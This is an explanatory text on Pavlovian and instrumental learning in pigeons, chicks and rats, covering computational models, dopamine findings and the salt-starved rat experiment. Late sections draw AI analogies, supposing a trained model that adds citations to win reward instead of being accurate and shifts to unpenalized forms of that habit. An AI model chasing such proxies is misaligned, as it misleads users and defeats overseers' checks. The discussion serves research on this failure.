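When only the cup moved, the chicks that had to walk away improved at first and then got worse. They learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape on the wall, which marked the place where they and the cup would meet, and then to turn and eat. With practice, they began to turn toward the cup too early, and once they had turned, they always chased it. One chick in the other group got around the problem by holding its head high and sidestepping along the alley with its eyes on the tape above the cup. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup like the others.

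Dayan and colleagues treat the chicks as another case of a Pavlovian response overriding a learned action, in which the sight of food triggers approach. Hershberger instead thought that a chick chooses what it wants to see grow larger, not the steps it takes, and that its legs automatically reduce the difference between what it sees and what it wants to see. On his account, when the effect of walking is reversed, each correction increases that difference, which leads the chick to keep walking the wrong way.

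The sidestepping chick fits both explanations, because it did well only while it was not looking at the cup. Hershberger's explanation accounts better for the lower success rate when the walls moved too, since more of what the chick saw was reversed. But those chicks also lacked the fixed landmark that helped the others, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The chicks are also weaker evidence than the pigeons for a response to a learned signal, because the chicks were chasing the food itself.

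### A model of the competition

In Dayan and colleagues' model of the pigeons, the simulated bird either withholds the peck (N) on each trial, which earns a reward of 1, or pecks (G), which earns 0. It estimates the average reward on a trial (v), the average reward from withholding (q_N), and the average reward from pecking (q_G). After each trial, v and the estimate for the action the bird took both move part of the way toward the reward it received.

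A purely instrumental bird would compare how much better each action is than average, q_N − v against q_G − v. Its probability of withholding would be

p(N) = σ(μ[(q_N − v) − (q_G − v)]) = σ(μ[q_N − q_G])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and μ sets how strongly the bird favors the better action. The value v cancels because it affects both actions equally. Once the bird has learned that q_N = 1 and q_G = 0, it withholds with probability σ(5) when μ = 5, which is about 99 percent of trials.

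The Pavlovian response enters as a pull toward pecking, equal in size to v. The pull has weight ω, between 0 and 1, and the instrumental comparison has the remaining weight, 1 − ω. Nothing pulls the bird toward withholding in the same way, so v no longer cancels:

p(N) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(q_N − q_G) − ωv])

The table gives this probability for a bird that has learned exactly what each action earns, with μ = 5.

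| Value of the lit key, v | Withholds, ω = 0.2 | Withholds, ω = 2/3 | Withholds, ω = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

In the right-hand column, earning food makes a bird more likely to lose later meals, because each meal raises the light's value and strengthens the pull toward pecking. The same may have happened with the Brelands' pigs. A bird that had earned food on every recent trial would hold back from pecking on only 5 percent of the next trials. As it pecked and lost food, it would value the light less, and the pull would weaken again. Schwartz noted that the Williams birds' pecking did wax and wane.

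Behavior can settle where these effects balance. Because withholding earns 1 and pecking earns 0, the average reward equals the fraction of trials on which the bird withholds. At the balance point v = p(N), so p has to satisfy

p = σ(μ[1 − ω − ωp])

With μ = 5, the solution is about 0.95 for ω = 0.2 and about 0.38 for ω = 0.8. For ω = 2/3, it is exactly 0.5 whatever the value of μ, because the bracket is then zero and σ(0) = 0.5.

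A bird that always took the action with the stronger total pull would do no better. As μ grows, the solution for any ω above one half approaches (1 − ω)/ω, which is 0.25 for ω = 0.8. Choosing more decisively makes the bird lose more food because the total pull includes the pull toward the key.

At the balance point, all of the bird's estimates are correct. With ω = 0.8, it gets food on 38 percent of trials and values the light at 0.38. It has also learned that withholding a peck always brings food and pecking never does. The fault is in the fixed link that turns a high value into a peck. Neither more experience nor a more accurate critic would help, because there is no error left to correct. This differs from all three uses of a critic in training a policy, where bad predictions do harm through what the policy learns. The pigeon's prediction is accurate and does harm by acting on behavior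 directly.

The model assumes this link but doesn't explain it. Dayan and Seymour (2009), in *Values and actions in aversion*, attribute such responses to evolution, which gives animals reactions they don't have to learn but can't adapt when those reactions do harm. In the wild, approaching signs of food usually helps an animal get it. Because ω is a free parameter, the model can also fit almost any rate of pecking. Ten of the 13 Williams birds pecked on fewer than 47 percent of trials, which in this model means an ω below 2/3. The value of 0.8 therefore describes an unusually persistent bird.

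Dayan and colleagues extended the idea to a maze, where the pull can affect a whole route. Their simulated animal heads for food just inside a fence while a light that it associates with food shines elsewhere. When ω is small, the animal still takes a good path. When ω is large, it goes to the light first from almost anywhere in the maze. At intermediate values, the outcome depends on where it starts. They compare this to the behavior of dogs that Wolfgang Köhler released behind a fence with food on the other side. Dogs that started far from the food ran around the fence, but those that started close ran straight at the food and failed to reach it.

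### Why the failure may grow with practice

With ω = 0.8, the simulated pigeon withholds its peck on half the trials at first, and later on only about 40%. It doesn't perform well early on, so this version of the model doesn't reproduce the behavior of the Brelands' animals, which learned their tasks before they began to fail.

Dayan and colleagues suggest that the animal gets worse with training because its trained action shifts from planning to habit, the same shift that leaves an extensively trained rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. While an animal still plans, it can foresee that handling the coin will delay the food, which should make the handling easier to suppress. Once it relies on stored values instead, the Pavlovian pull competes on equal terms with the stored value of the trained action, and may win.

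This hypothesis explains the timing of the failure, which neither instinctive drift nor the rising value of the coin fully explains. It also predicts that damage to the brain areas that support habit should reduce such misbehavior, and that damage to those that support planning should increase it. Dayan and colleagues proposed experiments of this kind but did not carry them out.

Other findings fit the hypothesis less well. Sanabria and colleagues' omission schedule nearly eliminated pecking even in birds with about 200 earlier sessions, which one might expect to be the hardest to change. But those sessions had not required any action, so they may not have built the kind of habit the hypothesis is about. The model of Lesaint and colleagues also accounts for persistent pecking without any shift. It contains a planner that correctly predicts throughout that pecking cancels the food, but in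 persistent birds the attraction of the key outweighs the planner's influence. Correct predictions may therefore not be enough to stop the pecking if the planner has too little influence. Many people also find it hard to learn to hold back from acting when holding back earns the reward.

If ω can change, an animal could learn to rely less on its innate responses in situations where they keep failing. Dayan and colleagues compare this control to willpower, which on this view weakens an urge's influence without changing what the person values.

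### Artificial agents with a Pavlovian module

An ordinary actor-critic program can't fail the way the pigeon does, because its value function isn't tied to any particular action. Some programs do use value to choose actions. A chess program, for example, may pick the move that leads to the most promising position, but the value it uses is that of the resulting position. If a move cancels a reward, the move's value falls and the program stops choosing it. An agent would behave like the pigeon only if a high value made it favor one kind of action regardless of what that action led to.

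Engineers have begun to build such links on purpose. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated a group of agents, such as drones, searching for a hidden target among obstacles and in areas without GPS. A Pavlovian module learns what features of the radio environment predict about a place, then biases the agent's choice of action toward or away from it. The simulated agents learned faster than standard reinforcement learning programs and spent less time in areas of high uncertainty. The paper also describes earlier designs with related aims, including PAL, which adds a fear signal to the choice of action, and MaxPain, which learns about reward and punishment separately and so explores more cautiously.

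These benefits depend on the bias leading agents toward informative places and away from hazards, as it generally does in the navigation task. Similarly, a pigeon loses no food by pecking in autoshaping. A counterpart to the omission schedule would put a promising signal where approaching it made the agent lose the target. The agent might do poorly in such a task. Its design shifts control between habit-like and planned estimates according to which has been more reliable, but the Pavlovian bias acts on the two combined, so a better plan would not by itself remove the bias. A designer could let the weight of the bias fall when it kept reducing reward, as Dayan and colleagues suggest animals might, or could set the weight to zero.

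Language models trained with a critic normally have no such link. Developers usually drop PPO's value function after training, so a high value estimate can't push the finished model toward any particular response. If a trained model fixates on something that merely predicts reward, the cause must be something its policy learned.

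## Rats that approach the signal and rats that approach the food

Rats, like pigeons, vary in how they respond to a signal for food. In the standard experiment, a lit lever slides out of the wall for 8 seconds and retracts, and then a food pellet drops into a cup a few centimeters away, regardless of what the rat does. Some rats run to the lever and sniff, grab and bite it until it retracts, then go to the cup. This is called sign-tracking. Others go to the cup as soon as the lever appears and wait there, which is called goal-tracking. Many rats do some of both.

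Both kinds of rat can eat every pellet, so you could not distinguish them by their rewards alone. They differ in their brains and in what they do when experimenters spoil the food, stop delivering it, or deliver it only if the rat leaves the lever alone.

### Dopamine in two lines of rats

Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, studied two lines of rats bred over about 20 generations for high or low activity in an unfamiliar place. Rats from the more active line consistently became sign-trackers, and those from the less active line became goal-trackers. In sessions of 25 trials, about 90 seconds apart, the two lines developed their responses at about the same rate. Rats that got the lever and the food at unrelated times developed neither response, so both lines must have learned that the lever predicted food.

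The lever itself had become more rewarding to the sign-trackers, however. In a later test, a rat could make the lever appear for 2 seconds by poking its nose into a port, but no food followed. Both lines poked this port more than one that did nothing, and the sign-trackers' preference was stronger.

The researchers also measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, in five rats from each line. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew over six sessions and the response to the food shrank, as in the monkeys that learned to expect juice. In the goal-trackers, the response to the food did not shrink and the response to the lever did not reliably grow. Ordinary laboratory rats showed the same two patterns. The goal-trackers' results are hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine always signals a prediction error, because these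 rats had also learned to expect the food, so it should have stopped surprising them.

In another experiment, some rats received flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, before each of their first seven sessions. On the drug, neither line showed much of its usual response. In the eighth session, without the drug, the goal-trackers went to the cup about as readily as rats that had never received the drug. The sign-trackers still did not approach the lever, and they had not become goal-trackers. The drug had prevented the sign-trackers from learning their response, while the goal-trackers had learned theirs without showing much of it.

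Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine isn't needed for every kind of learning about rewards. In their view, it gives some signals incentive salience, a motivational pull that makes the signal itself attractive. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* also favors this interpretation, citing experiments in which switching off dopamine neurons while the signal was present disrupted learning to approach the signal (sign-tracking) but not learning to approach the place where food arrives (goal-tracking).

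The bred lines differ in other ways, including their sensitivity to drugs that act on dopamine, so breeding may account for part of the flupenthixol result. The response also depends on the signal. In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, Roughley and Killcross (2019) took rats capable of either response and used a lever to draw out sign-tracking and a click to draw out goal-tracking. A click gives a rat nothing to approach or bite. "Sign-tracker" therefore describes how a rat tends to respond to a certain kind of signal, and the same rat may go to the cup when the signal is a sound.

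### A planner combined with values for objects

In *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014) proposed that every rat has two learning systems, one that plans and one that attaches values to separate features of the surroundings, such as the lever and the cup. In their model, rats differ in how much weight each system gets.

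The planner learns what situation each action leads to and where the food arrives. Food comes whether the rat goes to the lever or the cup, but a rat already at the cup can eat it one step sooner. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, used a discount factor of 0.8 per step, so food two steps after choosing the cup is worth 0.8² = 0.64, and food three steps after choosing the lever is worth 0.8³ = 0.51. The planner scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one, which gives A = 0 for going to the cup and A = −0.13 for going to the lever.

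The feature system scores an action by the value V of the object it is directed at, without considering routes, and adjusts that value using prediction errors. The lever's value rises when the rat handles it and food follows, and the cup's value rises when the rat waits there and food follows. But the cup stays in the chamber between trials, and its value falls when the rat keeps visiting it and finding it empty. The lever appears only when food is about to come, so it doesn't lose value this way.

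The model then adds the two scores with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

P(action) = (1 − ω) · A(action) + ω · V(object)

Actions with a higher P are more likely, though the choice remains partly random.

In a rough calculation from the published settings, setting off for the lever pulls its value, V, toward 0.8V in each trial, and handling it just before the food arrives pulls V toward 0.8. These pulls cancel when (0.8V − V) + (0.8 − V) = 0, so V settles near 0.67. The cup's value would settle there too if it lost nothing between trials, but Cinotti and colleagues subtract 10 percent of it after each long gap and 1 percent after each short one. If the rat waits at the cup on every trial, the cup's value settles near 0.16 with long gaps and 0.52 with short ones. The table shows how often a rat with these values would choose the lever, ignoring the option of going elsewhere.

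| Weight of the feature system, ω | Chooses the lever, long gaps (%) | Chooses the lever, short gaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 47 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 56 |
| 1 | 97 | 73 |

Given the same trials and the same food, a rat that relies on planning mostly goes to the cup, and one that relies on the features mostly goes to the lever. Lesaint and colleagues produced both kinds of rat, and the intermediate ones, in simulations by changing only ω.

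The model resembles the earlier one of pigeons, in which ω set the strength of a fixed pull toward pecking, but it gives no action a special status. The attraction comes from giving an object the same value in every situation. When Lesaint and colleagues replaced the feature system with an ordinary value function, sign-tracking disappeared whatever the weight. An ordinary value function can give the cup one value during a trial and another between trials, so it eventually matches the planner.

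The same mechanism can explain the dopamine recordings. A sign-tracker attends to the lever, whose value comes to predict the food, so the prediction error moves from the food to the lever. A goal-tracker attends to the cup, whose value keeps falling between trials, so food in the cup remains a little better than expected. In the model, flupenthixol blocks the prediction errors that the feature system needs, but the planner learns without them. A further assumption in the model is that the drug makes choices more random, which would hide goal-tracking until the drug is gone.

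The model is less able to explain the effect of injecting the drug into the accumbens of trained rats. Real rats engage less with the lever from the first trial after the injection, but simulated rats first have to relearn its value. Dopamine may therefore affect how strongly a learned signal attracts the rat at that moment, as the incentive-salience account holds, as well as what the rat learns.

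### Testing the empty cup

If empty visits lower the cup's value, shorter gaps between trials should produce more goal-tracking and a smaller dopamine response to the food. Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*. Over ten days, they gave 7 rats gaps of about 60 seconds and 12 rats gaps of about 120 seconds. The rats with long gaps spent about 15 seconds of each gap in the cup, and those with short gaps spent about 7.

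The rats with long gaps did more sign-tracking, as predicted. Those with short gaps mostly went to the cup early in training. Later, when the lever appeared, they usually went to the cup for about 2 seconds and then moved to the lever. The model predicts the move to the cup but not the subsequent move to the lever.

Dopamine release at the food stayed above its resting level in the long-gap rats but faded with training in the short-gap rats, which ended up with the classic pattern of a response to the signal and none to the food. This suggests that the goal-trackers' persistent dopamine response to food in the 2011 study could have come from a prediction error about the cup. But the long-gap rats also had a larger response to the lever, which the model had not predicted. The dopamine differences are also fairly weak when each rat counts once instead of once per session, and would then pass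 the usual statistical threshold only in a one-sided test.

A bigger problem is that the experiment changed the length of the gap between trials rather than access to the cup itself. Longer gaps can help animals learn more from each trial, as they did for the mice that learned to expect sugar water. Lee and colleagues think their two groups learned at similar rates, since both were already responding in the first session, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't settle this. Closing the cup between trials while keeping the gap the same would be a cleaner test.

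Even a clean result would support only one half of the model, the feature system. As Cinotti and colleagues point out, the effect of the gap comes entirely from that system, so it isn't strong evidence that there is also a planner.

Some evidence for a lasting difference between rats comes from a separate task. In *Reward-Mediated, Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning Mechanisms in Pavlovian and Instrumental Tasks Are Related*, Moin Afshar, Cinotti and colleagues (2023) first measured sign-tracking in 20 rats. They then let the rats choose between two levers, each of which usually opened its own pair of ports, where the rat might find a reward. On 30 percent of trials, a lever opened the other lever's ports instead. After a reward on one of these trials, a rat relying on stored values tends to choose the same lever again, while a planner tends to switch, because the other lever is the better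 way back to those ports. Rats that sign-tracked more relied more on stored values, but the researchers found no such link between sign-tracking and planning. Goal-trackers may therefore be less drawn to signals without being better planners.

### A rival explanation based on recalled food

Kaveri and Nakahara (2014), in *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking*, explain both kinds of rat without a planner. In their model, the lever does two things when it appears. It acts as a signal in its own right, and it calls up a memory of the food that has followed it. Each gets its own prediction of reward, and the total prediction is their sum:

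V = V(sign) + V(goal)

The first part draws the rat to the lever and the second draws it to the cup. The rat sign-tracks with probability σ(5[V(sign) − V(goal)]), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the pigeon model.

The simulated rats differ in two learning rates, α and η. Prediction errors train both parts at rate α. The memory strengthens at rate η whenever food follows the lever, with or without a prediction error, and it also trains the goal part directly. Simulated sign-trackers have α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, and simulated goal-trackers have α = 0.01 and η = 0.2. With both rates at 0.1, the simulated rats first prefer the cup and gradually switch to the lever, as some real rats do.

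This model explains the flupenthixol result differently. While the drug blocks prediction errors, a goal-tracker still builds up its memory that food follows the lever, but it does not learn the full response. Once the drug is gone, this memory allows the prediction of reward to form quickly, so the rat soon learns the rest.

Both models reproduce the main behavior and dopamine patterns, so those results can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, Kaveri and Nakahara suggested making the food unattractive, as in the earlier test of lever-pressing rats. A rat that plans should then go to the cup less. The memory in their current model records only whether food came, so a loss of appetite would change nothing until the rat had new experience.

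### Spoiling the food or taking it away

Experimenters have since tried this, usually by making rats ill after they eat the food. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that after the researchers devalued the sugar solution, rats went less often to the place where it was delivered but interacted somewhat more with the lever. This fits the idea that goal-tracking relies on planning and sign-tracking on stored values.

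Whether the illness treatment reduces sign-tracking depends on where the rats become ill. In *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, Townsend and Smith review several studies in which sign-tracking persisted after the treatment, and more recent ones in which it declined because the rats became ill in the chamber where they had been trained. In the earlier studies, the rats may have learned that the food was bad in the place where they became ill, but not in the training chamber. If so, sign-tracking depends more on the food's current value than either model allows.

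Gillis and Morrison (2019), in *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, found that sign-trackers were slower than goal-trackers to stop responding during extinction, when the food was taken away altogether. The neural activity that the lever produced in their nucleus accumbens also lasted longer. The comparison is tentative because that part of the study included only seven rats. The recordings are also evidence against a complete separation between the two kinds of behavior, because activity in the same brain region reflected how vigorously rats approached both the lever and the cup.

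In 2025, Townsend and Smith compared extinction with an omission schedule in 40 rats that had mostly become sign-trackers. The lever stopped predicting food for 20 of them, while for the other 20, pressing it cancelled the pellet. Lever presses fell by about the same amount in both groups over five sessions, which suggests that both had largely given up sign-tracking.

A scorer used video to classify what each rat was doing, second by second, in ten trials of a session. By the last session, the rats under extinction had almost entirely turned to other things. Most rats under omission still directed at least 80 percent of their scored behavior at the lever, but they had shifted from biting and grabbing it to sniffing it, facing it and touching it lightly. The paper's abstract lists biting among the behaviors that seemed to persist, but its detailed results show that gentler behaviors largely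 replaced it.

The rats had learned to avoid losing much of their food while staying close to the signal. They were more flexible than a pigeon that keeps losing most of its meals, although they never stopped pressing completely. Counting pecks could miss similar behavior, since a pigeon might stop pecking and still hover at the key. Even before the rule changed, the number of presses was a poor measure of what the rats had learned. One rat hardly pressed the lever and never entered the cup while the lever was out, so it seemed to have learned nothing, but video showed it sniffing and lightly touching the lever.

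### What the division implies for trained models

During ordinary training, a sign-tracker and a goal-tracker can have identical histories of signals and rewards. A trainer looking only at the rewards would have no reason to prefer either. The difference begins to matter when the signal no longer leads to a valued reward, such as when the rat stops wanting the food or when touching the lever cancels it.

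The same could happen with a trained model. Suppose that in training, answers with citations are nearly always the accurate ones, and a reward model gives them high scores. One policy might learn to be accurate and another to add citations, and both could score equally well. Telling them apart would require questions for which the available citations support a wrong answer. The rats show that two kinds of learner can have the same history of reward, but not how often training produces both. The bred lines started with inherited differences, whereas two copies of a model may differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data.

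Good behavior in a test may not show what a model has learned. In Cinotti and colleagues' simulations, rats dominated by the feature system can behave like goal-trackers if the gaps are short enough, because the cup then keeps most of its value. A whole population could look like goal-trackers until someone lengthened the gaps. A measure can also be too narrow, as the lever counts were. If developers penalized a model for one visible form of relying on citations, it might switch to another form that the penalty didn't cover.

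The lever keeps its high value in the feature system because food always follows it. The corresponding remedy for a model would be to include many training examples in which the answer has citations but is wrong and scores low. This works only if whatever assigns the scores can recognize the wrong answers. A reward model that had learned to credit citations would give these wrong answers high scores, and the extra examples would strengthen the habit they were meant to remove.

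## Salt-starved rats that changed their response at once

In some studies, sign-tracking rats kept going to the lever even after the food it signaled had been paired with illness. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports almost the opposite. The experimenters taught rats to avoid a lever that signaled a disgustingly salty taste, then starved them of salt, which makes that taste pleasant. The rats went to the lever the first time they saw it in the new state, before they had tasted the salt in that state.

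### The experiment

The experimenters implanted tubes in the mouths of twelve rats so that they could deliver a solution whether or not the rats wanted it. One lever slid out of the wall with a sound before each squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and a third lever came before nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

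After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that together produce a strong appetite for salt. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the levers appeared without any solution, so the rats could not taste the salt and discover that they now liked it.

When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers in general. Most of the rats had earlier taken a standard test for sign-tracking and goal-tracking, and the change was equally strong in both types.

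When the experimenters then delivered the salt water again, the rats made, about 40 times as often as before, the tongue and paw movements that rats make at pleasant tastes. Five days later, after the rats had eaten enough salt to recover, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the salt water in the meantime.

The experiment used only twelve rats, but nearly all of them changed in the same way, and earlier experiments had found milder versions of the effect. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that, the first time they were short of salt, drank a sour or bitter liquid that had previously been mixed with salt but no longer contained any. The new experiment showed that the effect could reverse a strong aversion. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made the rats readier to treat a lever as attractive.

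### Why a stored value cannot do this

Suppose the salty squirt is worth −1 to a rat with normal sodium and +1 to a depleted rat. As in the earlier example of the light and the food, each trial closes a tenth of the gap between the signal's stored value and the outcome. After 50 pairings, the lever's value is about −0.99. The injections do not change this value, because it changes only when the rat experiences a new outcome. The table shows the value for the rest of the experiment.

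| Stage | Stored value of the salt lever | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|
| End of training, normal sodium | −0.99 | Turned away |
| First presentation when depleted | −0.99 | Approached and nibbled |
| After ten presentations without salt | −0.35 | Still approached |
| After ten more, each followed by salt | +0.53 | Approached no more strongly than before |
| First presentation after recovery | +0.53 | Much less attracted |

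The stored value has the wrong sign on the first presentation, and presentations without salt can only move it closer to zero. Making it positive would take seven pairings with the now-pleasant salt. The stored value is wrong again after recovery, because it would still be positive from the rats' latest, good experiences of the salt.

Giving the critic the body's state as an extra input would not solve the problem. "Lever while depleted" would then have its own value, but the critic could not have learned it because the rats had never been depleted. The value would be either the critic's initial one or one carried over from "lever while normal," which was strongly negative.

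### Where the new value could come from

A planner does better than a stored value in one respect, because it knows what the lever leads to. It can calculate

V(lever, body) = Σ P(outcome | lever) × r(outcome, body)

The rats had learned the first term, the probability that salt follows the lever. The second term is harder to explain. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that a planner relying on memory would recall only bad experiences of intense saltiness, so it would correctly predict salt and then avoid it.

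Rats sometimes fail in this way. In an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters tested them thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected, the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had earlier drunk the sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever. Dayan and Berridge note that the first group's plans may have reflected the sugar water's new value, but too uncertainly to override an old habit.

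Another explanation keeps the stored value and adjusts it to the present state of the body and brain. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which a factor κ (kappa) represents that state:

adjusted V = r + log κ + γV(next)

In the normal state κ = 1, so log κ = 0 and the lever keeps its learned value of −1 (nothing follows the salt, so the last term is zero). If depletion raises κ to about 7.4, log κ is 2 and the value becomes +1. A simpler version multiplies r by κ, but this can't make the lever attractive because −1 times a positive number is still negative.

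This describes the change without explaining how the brain makes it. If the same adjustment applied to every lever, the third lever's value would rise from 0 to 2 and the rats would have approached it too. The brain must therefore adjust only the value of the lever that signals salt, but a stored value does not record which outcome it came from. Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped develop the κ model, accept this and conclude that the rats' prediction must include what the outcome is as well as how good it was.

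Only part of the response can be innate. Rats must have learned that the metal lever signals salt, but their liking for salt when they are short of it can be inborn. The lever may remind them of the taste of salt, and the circuits that judge real tastes may then judge the expected taste by what the body currently needs. This would require much less than planning a route to a goal. It also fits an earlier finding, cited by Dayan and Berridge, that rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned when they first need salt.

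A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague also supports this explanation. One group of rats got salt water by pressing a lever and plain water without pressing. The other group got plain water by pressing and salt water without pressing. When the rats were later short of salt, both groups pressed the lever about equally, although only the first had a reason to. More salt during training did lead to more pressing. The expectation of salt seems to have made the rats generally eager to act, without guiding them to the action that had produced it.

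### What the brain measurements show

In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after they have been active. Fos increased most when salt-depleted rats saw the salt lever. In part of the nucleus accumbens, it was about 1,700 percent above the level in normal rats. It also rose by more than 450 percent in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Depletion without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The groups were small, and the increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region often linked to planning, was not statistically reliable.

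Fos does not show whether dopamine neurons responded at the moment the lever appeared. Direct measurements suggest that dopamine responds differently to the taste of salt and to a signal for it. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) found that the dopamine response to the taste changed with sodium depletion, even in rats that had never been depleted before. But *Parallels and Overlap*, a review that describes the same experiments, reports no dopamine response to a signal for salt in depleted rats that had learned the signal only while their sodium was normal.

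The innate part of the explanation therefore has good support, since the brain can revalue the taste without practice. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, found that this dopamine response dropped sharply once rats had taken in enough sodium to replace what they had lost, just before their behavior changed. It is less clear how the rats apply the new value to the lever. If the lever produces no dopamine burst until a rat has had good experiences of the salt, the rats' instant approach may depend on another pathway.

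### Byrnes's reading for AI alignment

In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treated the experiment as a case of successful inner alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goal its programmers intended. He compared the programmers to the genome, which had produced rats that sought salt the first time they needed it.

His explanation divided the brain into a part that learns a model of the world and a part that supplies rewards. The second part has a hardwired rule that gives a reward when the animal is short of salt and expects to taste some. The difficulty is that the first part builds its model from scratch, so no particular neuron comes labeled as "expecting salt." Byrnes considered three solutions:

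- The cortex might produce a prediction of every input it receives, including taste, which the reward system could use directly.
- The cortex might earn rewards for sending a special signal whenever the animal tastes salt, and then send the same signal when imagining it. Byrnes worried that it could also learn to send the signal whenever the animal was short of salt.
- A separate learner, trained by the real taste of salt, might discover which patterns of brain activity come just before it. This was his favorite.

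The AI version of the third idea would be a module that learns to recognize what a system is thinking about from its internal activity, then rewards the system for thinking about the right things. Byrnes was unsure whether this was a good design.

One of several objections from readers was that rewarding the thought of salt doesn't by itself explain why a rat would go and get some. Byrnes changed his account so that the rat was rewarded when its expectation of salt rose and penalized when it dropped the idea. Another commenter argued that ordinary planning programs could pass the rats' test. Byrnes agreed that they could if they could query the true reward function for situations they had never been in, but not if they had to learn about rewards from past situations.

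The most fundamental objection came from a commenter who disputed that the rats were a success. The commenter argued that evolution selected for passing on genes, but produced animals with a complicated set of drives and no concept of that goal. In the commenter's view, the salt drive looks like a simple, successfully installed goal only because people have similar drives. Byrnes replied that he was comparing programmers not to evolution but to the genome, which builds a reward system to guide learning within one lifetime. His reply addresses a different question from the commenter's. The rats show that a hardwired system can steer a learned one in a new situation, but they don't show that designers would get the intended drive by selecting for good results.

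In 2022 Byrnes withdrew part of his account. Nibbling the lever had never produced salt, so it made little sense to call it a plan to get salt. He now thought that expecting something good makes a rat vigorously do whatever it has in mind, and the lever had just caught its attention.

Byrnes replaced the post in 2024 with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, which tries to explain why the salt rats adjusted at once but the thirsty rats did not. It distinguishes a general prediction of how well things are going, which he compares to a critic, from many specific predictions, such as that salt is about to arrive. In his account, innate circuits combine the specific predictions with the state of the body. He suggests that the specific predictions mostly cover the next few seconds. That could explain the difference, because salt followed its lever immediately, while the thirsty rats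 had to press, walk to the drink and open a flap.

One of Dickinson and Balleine's experiments provides some evidence for this. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever for food but did not open the flap to get it. Byrnes also says that salt and sugar water may simply differ, and that the salt rats might have generalized from mild, unnoticed shortages earlier in life. In January 2026 he added that, at least in people, some specific predictions seem to reach further ahead than he had suggested.

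Byrnes also objects to Dayan and Berridge calling the rats' prediction "model-based," because that uses one term for both innate circuits and learned planning. The distinction matters for AI because a program can learn an excellent model of the world and still have no way to judge an outcome whose value has changed.

### Which artificial learners can revalue

A reward model has the same weakness as the stored value in the table. Suppose raters approved of answers recommending a software package that later turns out to have a serious security flaw. The reward model will probably keep scoring those answers highly until developers retrain it. This failure can be worse in a reward model than in an animal, because a rat can sometimes correct the value of a signal without new experience. But the rat's advantage is limited to needs that evolution has prepared it for, and perhaps to outcomes only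 seconds away.

Some artificial learners have an equivalent. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, can apply the actual rules for winning to positions it has never seen. MuZero, a later program, learns to predict rewards from past ones, so if the rule for winning changed, its predictions would be wrong until it had played under the new one.

A closer parallel is homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which reward depends on how far an outcome moves the body toward an ideal state. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, define the reward as

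r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here H is the body's sodium level, K is the amount of sodium the animal expects from the taste, and D measures the distance from the ideal level. If the ideal is 10, K is 2 and D is the square of the distance, an agent already at 10 gets a reward of 0 − 4 = −4. An agent at 4 gets 36 − 16 = +20 from the same taste. K starts at an innate value, so the reward can have the right sign even on the first taste.

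As built, this agent would still fail the lever test because it chooses actions by stored values that it updates only after acting. To pass, it would have to predict K when the lever appeared and calculate the reward from its current sodium level before choosing.

Developers could similarly build a reward model that predicts separate properties of an answer, such as accuracy, length and risk, and combines them using adjustable weights. Changing the weights would revalue every answer at once, provided the predictions were accurate and covered whatever had changed. The policy would still tend to give the answers that the old weights favored until developers trained it again. A language model can sometimes adjust sooner if the prompt mentions the change, but how well it adjusts depends on what it has learned about similar cases.

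## Game-playing agents that stop at a step toward the goal

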